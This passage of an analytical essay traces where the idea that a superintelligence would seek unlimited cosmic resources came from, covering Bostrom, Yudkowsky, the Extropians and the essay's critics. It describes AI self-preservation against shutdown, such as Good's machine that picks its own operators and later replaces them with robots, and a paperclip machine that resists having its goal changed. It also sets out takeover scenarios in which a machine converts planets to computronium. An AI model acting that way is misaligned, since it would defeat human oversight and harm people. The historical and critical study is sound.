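Hanson's Great Filter, the barrier he inferred from the absence of visible alien life, depends on the same prediction. In the 1998 version, Hanson listed nine steps, from a suitable star system through single-celled life, sex and tool-using animals to an explosion of colonies, and placed humanity at the eighth. Competition makes the last step look easy. Hanson later estimated that the human population doubled about once every thousand years in the farming era. At that rate it would grow by a factor of about 10^301 in a million years, so even a slowly growing population would soon, by cosmic standards, have to spread or stop growing. Hanson thought that signs of alien life would probably be bad news, because they would suggest that the early steps are easy and that more of the filter lies ahead.

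People cannot easily tell whether a past step was difficult, because they would not exist unless every past step had succeeded. Hanson illustrated this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the attempt almost always fails. When all five do open in time, the last three take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. Difficult steps should therefore appear to have taken about equally long on a planet where they all succeeded. Hanson found about five roughly equal periods between major changes in the fossil record, which fits the view that several past steps were hard, though he admitted that changes in the early environment complicated this interpretation.

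In 2021, Hanson and several colleagues published a later model, of what they called "grabby aliens", that included hard steps. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) describes the hypothesis that civilisations arise rarely but often fill the space around them soon afterwards. If so, most regions may already be full, and humans see an empty one because they could have evolved only where no expanding civilisation had yet arrived. The paper finds this in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on the largest scales. Kipping notes that other researchers have also forcefully challenged the hard-steps model.

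Kipping's own calculation leaves out hard steps and depends only on how often a self-spreading technology arises, how fast it travels and when it could first have started. If it travels at a tenth of the speed of light and could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now had it arisen more than about once per million galaxies. Near the speed of light, once per billion galaxies would be enough. Kipping assumes that the technology never stops once it has started, so these figures limit how often unstoppable expansion can have begun, but they cannot show that competition leads to it.

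The empty sky is therefore weak evidence about the prediction. People would see the same sky if life were extremely rare or if civilisations were common but none expanded. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds the possibility that machines are already expanding, but too faintly for astronomers to notice. Rare life is the simplest of these explanations, because it does not require every civilisation to behave the same way.

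### Which goals would win, in space and among AIs

Even if competition does favour expansion, the winners may not want expansion for its own sake. A civilisation that cares about happy lives could spread as fast as it can, and start creating those lives only when there is nothing left to claim. This might slow it very little, since its probes would only have to carry some extra instructions. If these slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Even that would eventually matter in an endless race, but the race has to end because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

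Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, discusses this idea as the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and differ only in what they finally do with the resources. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may fail against "locusts", his name for agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Even an agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would regret the waste, so it would have a reason, which a locust lacks, to agree with others to slow down.

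Dealing with locusts would therefore mean stopping them from arising or growing powerful. Carlsmith favours a good deal of such prevention but finds the control it would require frightening, because whoever held that control could also stifle growth and discovery, or become a tyrant.

Bostrom's 2004 paper raised similar worries about life on Earth. He imagined uploads that outsource more and more of their mental abilities to specialised modules until no conscious being is left. He also imagined conscious workers who have no time for humour, love or play because of competition. He argued that only a singleton could prevent these outcomes if competition favoured them, but he thought the evidence did not justify confidence about whether it would.

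AI systems could compete in this way without space travel. Natural selection requires only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems already differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy what sells. AI generations can also be far shorter than human ones. Selection could therefore change what AI systems typically do, and reduce human influence, even if no single system set out to gain power.

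But which systems spread depends on who copies them. As long as people decide which systems to keep, selection favours those that are useful, only appear useful, or perhaps are awkward to switch off. A tendency to gather resources would become more common if it helped a system to be kept or copied, as it might if owners rewarded results without asking how the system got them. If regulators made owners withdraw such systems, selection would make the tendency rarer.

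## Cosmic resources as a measure of what is at stake

Writers on risk measure what humanity would lose by dying out partly by estimating the cosmic endowment. This is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. Even someone who doubts that anybody will colonise the stars can ask what would be lost if humanity died out before it had the chance. These writers count the remaining years of everyone alive and also every life that those resources could have supported, so the larger the endowment, the greater the loss they attribute to extinction.

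### Extinction and lost potential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) graded risks by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would suffer) and probability. He defined an existential risk as one that would either end intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He added that if future generations count, the harm grows by a factor that depends on how heavily one discounts the future.

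The word "potential" makes Bostrom's definition of existential disaster depend on the transhumanist ideal. His existential disasters include "crunches", in which human life goes on but people never become posthuman, meaning far more intelligent and capable and much longer-lived. One of his examples was a religious or ecological world government that uses surveillance or mind control to hold back technology forever. Such a government might keep ten billion people healthy and content until the sun grew too hot, and this would still be an existential disaster by his definition. Someone who doesn't share the ideal might find that world stifling, but would hardly consider it as bad as extinction.

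Little of the paper's advice depends on this case, because Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction. His rule of thumb, "Maxipok", was to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. The rule does not require the largest possible future. He also did not consider it a disaster if a civilisation eventually used up everything within reach, because by then it would have realised a good part of its potential.

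### Lives lost per second

Bostrom's estimate of the multiplier first appeared in June 2002 in an online symposium of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Mark Walker, the journal's editor, invited the Extropians' list to read the papers, and More agreed to let people post comments there (Walker, 2002, *Practical CosmologyPapers*).

Ćirković, who later argued for civilisations that stay small, counted unused starlight as lost computation in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002). He estimated how much information a civilisation could process with a tenth of the energy that stars in the local supercluster of galaxies emit in a century, then divided this by a measure of the complexity of one human being. The result was about 10^46 human lifetimes lost for each century of delay.

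Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, thought this figure assumed too much, because no known technology comes close to capturing all that energy. He counted stars instead. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has roughly 10^13 of them. A computer the size of a planet, powered by one star, might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. The number of simulated people who could live at the same time is therefore

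10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If 10^38 people could be alive at once and each lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29.

The figure for the computer came from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury, who had proposed dismantling whole solar systems. That figure matters only if simulated people are conscious, so Bostrom also made an estimate for people with ordinary bodies. If each star could support 10^10 of them, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and about 30 trillion lives would be lost for each second of delay. Bostrom put the loss at "over ten trillion" and said that the exact numbers mattered less than the fact that they were huge.

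Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although these figures seem to call for haste. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of what they could provide. Raising the chance that colonisation ever happens by one percentage point gains at least as much, because it adds 1 per cent of the whole endowment to the expected total. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is far longer than any delay people could realistically cause.

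The number of stars and the number of lives per star do not affect the comparison between safety and speed, because they multiply both sides equally. Safety matters more than speed because the stars last so long, and this would be true even if there were only a thousand of them. The size of the endowment matters when someone compares reducing existential risk with a different kind of cause, such as treating malaria.

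Bostrom used "astronomical waste" in his title to mean what is lost by expanding late. *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopedia, notes that later writers usually mean what is lost by never expanding or by expanding badly, and suggests calling that "astronomical stakes".

### The price of reaching other galaxies

Bostrom stopped at the supercluster partly because other civilisations might already have taken regions further away. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how far a launch from our solar system could reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform. Because an acorn weighing about a gram can build a large structure that produces more acorns, they thought a 30-gram machine, including its AI, could land on an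 asteroid and build copies of itself. They used a 500-ton design from 1980 as the upper limit for the machine's mass.

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate mirrors and collectors around the sun. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed building it out of the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw material into orbit, where it becomes more collectors, which power more mining, so the power grows exponentially. If each round takes five years, Mercury is used up after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

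Electromagnetic guns or lasers would then launch the probes, which need rockets only for braking on arrival. The launch speed depends on the rocket, because a faster probe needs more fuel to stop. To allow for collisions with dust, Armstrong and Sandberg assumed 40 of the fastest probes for each galaxy and two of each slower kind. The last two columns of the table show how long the whole swarm would take to launch them all.

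| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram machines | Time with 500-ton machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title come from the energy needed to launch the probes. The fusion option needs 1.52 billion probes with 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy each, or 1.37 × 10^30 joules in all. The launchers waste half of the energy they receive, so the swarm must supply twice as much. It captures a third of the sun's output, about 1.27 × 10^26 watts, so supplying the energy takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

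This includes only the energy needed for the launch, not the work of inventing the machines. In *Space races*, Sandberg described the model as an existence proof that colonisation on this scale is physically feasible. Armstrong and Sandberg thought their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust were the weakest. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they supposed, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies nearest to us.

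By their figures, a bright galaxy has about 3 × 10^11 stars, so the antimatter probes could reach some 10^21 stars, 100 million times as many as Bostrom counted. If people could never leave the Milky Way, they would still have 2.5 × 10^11 stars, which at 10^10 people per star is room for about 300 billion times the present population. The multiplier is therefore enormous even if intergalactic travel is impossible, provided that people or their successors can live around other stars.

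Because the probes fly straight to their targets, colonists would be at most a few generations removed from the original launch. Armstrong and Sandberg pointed out that this leaves little time for the selection effect in Hanson's frontier model.

### Whether possible people count

*Eternity in six hours* ends by suggesting that, if humanity is alone, "we may hence be obliged" to protect this vast future much more carefully than people usually recognise. Besides physics, that conclusion requires a view about the value of people who do not yet exist and may never exist.

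On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, as in Taillandier's scalar future, the multiplier applies in full. This view also implies that never leaving the solar system would be almost as bad as extinction, even if humanity were happy there, because ten billion people around one star are a ten-trillionth of the 10^23 who could live in the supercluster.

Bostrom noted that the argument also requires that future lives be worth living, that one person's welfare not count for less because many others are also happy, and that the date of a life not matter much. He thought the conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but a constant rate of even 1 per cent a year is too high. At that rate, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 10^43 times less than one today, which more than cancels a factor of 10^38.

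The assumption that future lives will be good can also be disputed. The philosopher Émile Torres argues that colonists would evolve into many posthuman species that lived in constant fear of one another and often fought, causing great suffering. If the average life were worse than no life, a larger endowment would make expansion worse. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, objects that posthumans would leave evolved aggression behind. It admits that differing goals and ideologies could also cause conflict, but puts the burden of proof on those who expect war. That burden seems to fall on both sides, since anyone who multiplies by 10^38 needs some reason to think that the average life would be better than no life, and Torres needs a reason to think it would be worse.

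Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns intelligent life that originates on Earth, which need not be human. If machines killed everyone and then filled the galaxies with happy machine minds, someone who holds the total view would have to count those minds too, and might not consider the outcome a loss overall. On that view, the multiplier makes an AI catastrophe worse only if whatever replaces humanity has little value.

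The stakes look very different on a person-affecting view, which Bostrom described as one where our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. Extinction is then bad because of what it does to those people, and the lives that never begin are no loss to anyone. In 2003 he estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people, which he called a large disaster but "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, the endowment could matter only if people alive today might survive to enjoy it, perhaps through a cure for ageing, in which case they would have a reason to hurry.

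More than twenty years later he worked out the person-affecting case for AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by keeping their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, their life expectancy rises as long as

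(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. In a version where waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

The threshold of 97 per cent assumes that a person's thirteenth century of life is worth as much as the first. For someone who wanted 100 more years and placed no value on any beyond that, it would be 60 per cent. Bostrom also leaves aside the interests of all possible future generations. In his earlier paper, which took the total view, avoiding one percentage point of risk justified waiting 10 million years, whereas on the person-affecting view a far greater risk may not justify waiting ten years. The difference comes from the ethics, since the universe is the same size in both calculations.

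### The size of a loss and its probability

A catastrophe is not more likely because it would do more harm. Bostrom's opinion in 2002 was that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and this did not depend on how many people the stars could support. Cosmic resources could make an AI catastrophe more likely only if an AI wanted them.

A larger stake lowers the probability at which a risk deserves attention. Bostrom wrote that even a chance of about 1 per cent would merit serious concern "because of how much is at stake". But when 10^38 lives are at stake, almost no probability is too small to matter. A one in 10^20 chance of securing that many lives is worth 10^18 lives in expectation, over 100 million times the number of people now alive. Calculations with stakes this large therefore depend most on tiny probabilities, which nobody can estimate reliably.

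The argument can also demand too much of people alive today. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that a prominent longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on that and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

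With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and lowering that chance by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the United States. Policymakers there value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that this could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI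 risk was worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations counted for nothing.

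## How the assumption reached writing on AI risk, and whether its origin counts against it

The idea that an advanced AI would want cosmic resources developed between 1996 and 2003, largely in texts by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other subscribers to the Extropians' mailing list. Some of these writers named the earlier works they drew on. In other cases, the only evidence of influence is that the same people took part in the same discussions, or that two ideas are similar.

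### A hope becomes a threat

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced to the list on 18 November that he had published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". The Singularity was Vinge's term for the point at which greater-than-human minds appear and the future becomes impossible to foresee. Yudkowsky's summary offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He also promised to show that beings smarter than humans are utterly incomprehensible and that discussing life after the Singularity is therefore futile. This view gives no basis for predicting that such beings would want all the matter within reach, and his summary contains no such prediction.

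Yudkowsky did expect computing power to grow without limit, and he gave the argument in brief ten days later. Computers double in power every 18 months, which he took to mean 18 months as the researchers experience them. Once computers do the research, each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed, so the next one takes half as long. The doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on, for a total of 36 months, after which computing power "goes to infinity". Yudkowsky admitted in the same message that his arguments were "actually totally implausible", since a dish of bacteria never does outweigh the world. He signed off with "Up and Out", which sounds like More's "Forward! Upward! Outward!", but the similarity does not show that one slogan came from the other.

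A message from September 1998, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, provides better evidence. By Yudkowsky's (1998) own account, his transhumanist hopes came first, and Vinge's idea of the Singularity replaced them. He recalled that he had grown up with a copy of the book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* and had wanted to upload himself, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. Then he read a sentence of Vinge's about the Singularity and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

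For a while the new idea was just as hopeful. Yudkowsky had been sure that superintelligences, which he called "the Powers", would be ethical, and had concluded that he would survive and become one of them. In 1998 he still thought they would be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". The Powers might do this even if people posed no threat to them, because "simple efficiency may require it". This danger did not make him want to slow down. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity hardly depended on the odds, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

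Yudkowsky (1998) had not decided whether a superintelligence would need more matter. *Singularity Analysis* reduced human survival to a few questions, beginning with whether superintelligences would still care about efficiency and need atoms for anything, and then whether they would consider humans valuable. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". If they needed no atoms, people would probably get all the computing capacity they wanted or be left alone. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides and said that they changed every month. He gave a moderate probability to superintelligences finding an easy way out of this universe and leaving humanity untouched.

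In the same text he called it "totally improbable" that a superintelligence would keep an arbitrary goal programmed by humans. He expected such goals to fade as the machine rewrote itself, because nothing would justify them. He gave an 85 per cent chance that beyond some level of intelligence, rational goals were certain to win. The danger he saw in 1998 therefore came from a machine that had discovered what was truly good and found that humans were not part of it, which is nearly the opposite of a machine that goes on wanting paperclips forever.

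### One machine in place of many people

The Extropians imagined a future of free individuals and private property. McClellan reported in 1995 that they wanted to privatise even the oceans and the air. Yudkowsky, by contrast, came to imagine a future in which a single machine had the central role. He worked on this at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit created in July 2000, according to a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* (1999).

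In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) discussed how to build an AI that would benefit people and not harm them. In one future he considered, a superintelligence acts as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. It would control the use of planets in the way a computer's operating system controls which programs may use the memory and the processor, and anyone who wanted to live by other rules would need its permission.

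Yudkowsky expected one machine to have so much control because it would improve so quickly. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes a passage in which he described a "default scenario" where the first self-improving AI gains "nearly absolute physical power over our world." Leitl (2002), in *RE: Post Singularity Earth*, made a similar argument to the list. He thought the gap in technology between a Singularity "hot spot" and everywhere else would be so large that the hot spot would rule completely.

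That same month, a contributor to the list's thread *Re: Extreme camping* still held the older picture of many beings in competition, and advised emigrating into space early because those with "more and bigger guns" end up owning the resources. More had doubted the premise about speed in 1998. He was certain that human-level AI would come, but not that it would immediately lead to something drastically more intelligent.

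In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom thought the last step to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled". A machine without rivals would not face the competition in Hanson's frontier model, so the outcome would depend on what it wanted.

### Matter as a means

The Extropians saw spreading into space as part of a good life. When discussing superintelligence, list members began to treat matter as something that almost any rational being could use. In July 1999 a subscriber asked why anyone would destroy unique structures such as people to get raw material for "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Leitl answered that the atoms of a human body could produce much more diversity, much faster, if rearranged, and he called this "the rational agenda".

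Bradbury (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*, agreed with Leitl about the atoms but not about the motive. He estimated that a superintelligence could multiply its power supply by about 10^13 by taking apart a single planet to capture the sun's whole output. Denser computers would give another factor of about 10^8, for a total gain of about 10^21. Taking apart most of the other planets would add a factor of only three or four. After such gains, Bradbury thought, whatever a superintelligence could get by re-engineering humans would hardly merit its attention. He thought it was more likely to remove the Earth for blocking a communication laser, though he guessed, but could not promise, that sending the beam around the planet would be the better choice.

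*Re: Post Singularity Earth* made a similar point in 2002, putting the Earth "pretty far down on the computronium conversion schedule", well behind the moons Titan and Triton. This is only moderately reassuring, because the Earth would still be converted eventually. Diminishing returns protect people if the machine stops once the gains are small, or if it values people more than those gains. Bradbury had reasons to expect one or the other, but physics doesn't guarantee either.

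In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considered an AI that does not value growth at all. Asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, it converts the entire solar system into computers for the task and exterminates humanity along the way. Yudkowsky attributed such examples to an imaginary "skeptic" who doubts that anyone can define friendly behaviour, and his reply was fairly optimistic. He argued that everyone who hears the story knows at once that the AI has behaved badly. He thought the problem might disappear if programmers could build an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement.

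Bostrom's paperclip example appeared two years later. He first used it to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and might resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom then used the example again to show what could happen if well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake. The machine takes over the Earth and then more and more of space, but only to make more paperclips.

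The two examples differ in whether the machine's goal can be completed. The first machine is seeking a proof, so its demand for matter could in principle end when it has one. Bostrom's machine would always have another paperclip to make, because he wrote "as many as possible" into its goal. His example shows how an AI with an unlimited goal might behave, but it isn't evidence that programmers are likely to create one.

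Bostrom also gave a reason why the goal would last, whereas Yudkowsky had expected in 1998 that a superintelligence would discard arbitrary goals. A being that wants X will expect to get less of X if it turns itself into something that wants Y, so it has a reason not to change. Bostrom limited this argument to machines with a "clearly identified top goal", and said that it need not apply to people, who may not have one.

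Even so, neither man wanted to stop. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect them from nanotechnology. According to Reason's *Live from Extro-5*, hardly anything annoyed the Extropians as much as the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies.

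### Who invented the paperclip example

Most writers, including Ough and Burden, credit Bostrom with the paperclip example. But on 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in a message to the Extropians' list, without explaining where the idea came from. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer and must have written it earlier, so the dates do not settle who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky thinks he described it in an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find that message.

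The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* page first stated that Bostrom had described the example, then that it came from conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and later that Yudkowsky had mentioned it first on the Extropians' list. In January 2026, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that they might have originated it, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

The editors also changed the lesson. In Bostrom's version, people give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine whose makers tried to give it some other goal, but whose internal processes produced one that looks random to humans. To make this clearer, the editors renamed it a "squiggle maximizer", after tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask for. More careful instructions might prevent the first failure but would not prevent the second, so the difference matters to engineers.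 It matters less to the history, because all three candidates had been on the same mailing list.

### How firmly the texts are connected

| Possible influence | Evidence | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge on Yudkowsky's 1996 essay | Yudkowsky wrote that a sentence of Vinge's had decided his life's work | Stated |
| Extropian ideal on the same essay | Yudkowsky announced it on the Extropians' list | Shared people and venue |
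| Talk of computronium on *Creating Friendly AI* | Yudkowsky drew its list of common questions from unnamed mailing lists | Shared people and venue |
| The list's 1998 debate on Bostrom's 2003 paper | Bostrom cited it on the sudden arrival of superintelligence | Stated |
| *Creating Friendly AI* on the same paper | Bostrom cited it on friendliness as a top goal | Stated, but not for paperclips |
| Yudkowsky's paperclip message on Bostrom's example | Both men knew the list, but Bostrom credited nobody | Shared people and venue |
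| "Boundless Expansion" on the paperclip example | Both involve growth into space | Resemblance |

The documented links concern the sudden arrival of superintelligence and the need to give it good goals. Critics most need a link from the ideal of expansion to the prediction that a machine would want without limit, but the evidence for that link is the weakest. More evidence may exist, because the list began in 1991 and its public archive starts in 1996. Muehlhauser (2012) explains in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. He believes that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public many ideas that had first appeared on the list.

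### Warnings from outside transhumanism

The fear that machines would replace people is much older than the Extropians. Muehlhauser begins his timeline with the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world" and wanted people to destroy every one of them. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Both men argued from the machines' ability, so neither argument requires a machine that wants without limit. A machine that is better at everything might end up in charge even if its wants are modest.

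The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, added the idea that machines might improve themselves. In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute, credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion.

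By 1970, Good was also thinking about how a machine might protect itself. People had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, propose good pay for them and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", just as they should with politicians. His machine seeks control to stay switched on, and Bostrom later applied the same kind of reasoning to paperclips.

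Others had already imagined a single dominant machine and a machine that gathers resources. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that any nation led by a superior machine would come to dominate the world, so other nations would have to follow, and that the process would end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads from computer to computer. Muehlhauser counts the novel as an early depiction of a machine that develops the aims of preserving itself and acquiring resources.

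Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, is harder to classify. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, credit him with the suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Yudkowsky's 2001 version has the same problem and the same outcome on a larger scale, so it probably derives from Minsky's, although Yudkowsky did not name him. Minsky had ties to the transhumanists, having given the keynote at an Extropian conference and written an afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*. But someone who sees no value in space travel could still accept his example.

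Later writers set out such examples in language taken from economics and computer science. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. AI researchers adopted this picture of a rational agent. According to Burden, writers on AI risk began to use it too in the 2000s, which made their arguments more rigorous. He also notes that people do not obviously behave this way, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. If the picture is misleading, the error comes from a theory that economists and engineers shared, so abandoning transhumanism would not correct it.

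### More and Yudkowsky in 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI. Mindplex published an account by a self-described transhumanist who thought the debate felt like an Extropian revival festival. More stressed the danger of not building advanced AI, since ageing is killing everyone alive and AI might help against it. Yudkowsky held that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. He explained that the machine could kill people without hating them, if it wanted their atoms for something else.

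This is close to what he had told the list in 1998, but he now draws the opposite practical conclusion. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He also argued that nobody can inspect how today's language models work, and that a superintelligence built by the same methods would inevitably lead to extinction. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to a demand for perfect safety. Vita-More told the others that although they had known each other for decades, they were "not aligned".

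In Mindplex's account, the argument was mostly about whether people could make such a machine safe and what would be lost by waiting. Max More, who had made "Boundless Expansion" a principle, was less worried about AI than Yudkowsky, who had once told people to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Despite decades of shared history, they disagreed about what a superintelligence would do. Anyone who attributes Yudkowsky's fear to his Extropian background has to explain why More, whose Extropian background is even stronger, does not share it.

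### The critics who argue from lineage

Some critics had looked for the origin of such ideas in religion. In *A Superlative Schema* (2007), the rhetorician Dale Carrico compared extravagant hopes for technology to the unlimited power, knowledge and goodness that theologians ascribe to God, and noted that theologians had never comfortably reconciled these attributes. Burden reports that the astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in a coming Singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be carried up to heaven. A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be correct, even if the resemblance makes readers suspicious.

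Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres made a more detailed historical case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap so much that they are best understood together, and that they supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. They trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI.

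Much of Gebru and Torres's evidence concerns what leading figures have written, who belonged to several of the movements, and which wealthy sympathisers gave money to the companies and institutes. Some of these connections are beyond dispute. Julian Huxley promoted both transhumanism and eugenics, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky came from the Extropians' list. But Gebru and Torres are mainly concerned with why people try to build AGI and whether they should. They recommend systems with defined tasks, because engineers can test whether those are safe, and see no proper way to test a system that is supposed to do everything. That argument doesn't depend on the link to eugenics, and someone who fears a paperclip machine could accept it too.

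The science writer Adam Becker addresses the ideal of growth more directly in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires use visions of superintelligence and space settlement to present the growth of their businesses as a moral duty and to treat social problems as problems of technology. Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, also raises objections from physics and biology, for instance that Mars is a terrible place to live and that exponential growth would run into limits even in space. These are good objections to endless expansion as a plan. They have less force against the prediction that advanced AI would want without limit, because a machine with such wants could do enormous harm even if it never left Earth.

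In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that when people in the technology business imagine a superintelligence, they imagine an unrestrained company that pursues a single measure of success without limit. If he is right, the paperclip machine is a better description of its inventors' surroundings than of AI. His history is doubtful, since Bostrom was an academic philosopher and Good had worried about machines' motives long before. Even if Chiang is right about where the idea came from, engineers who work for such companies might still build machines that behave like those companies.

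Bell and Taillandier's history of transhumanist thought, published in the same year as *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes a much less uniform tradition. It includes Bernal, who was a Marxist, and Huxley, who hoped that the limits of the Earth would bring people together. A critic who groups all these people together can show that an idea was in circulation, but not that everyone in the group held it.

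### When an origin counts against a belief

The usual reply to such critics is that where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for order in the planets' orbits partly because he thought God had built the heavens on geometrical and musical harmonies, but astronomers accept his laws because the planets follow them. Likewise, a sound argument that a machine would seek resources without end would still be sound even if the person who first made it wanted to live forever.

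This reply is correct but doesn't dispose of the critics, because many people believe things on trust. Someone who has not studied the argument may still reason that intelligent people have thought about it for years and are worried. How much their worry is worth depends on whether they would have been worried anyway. Suppose a reader initially gives the prediction a 20 per cent chance of being true, and thinks that the experts would believe it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. On learning that they believe it, the reader should raise the chance to

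(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

Now suppose the reader discovers that the experts' background would have led them to believe it with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true. Their belief is then no evidence either way, so the chance that it is true goes back to 20 per cent, but no lower. A suspicious origin can remove a reason for accepting a belief, but it gives no reason to think the belief false unless that origin tends to produce more errors than truths.

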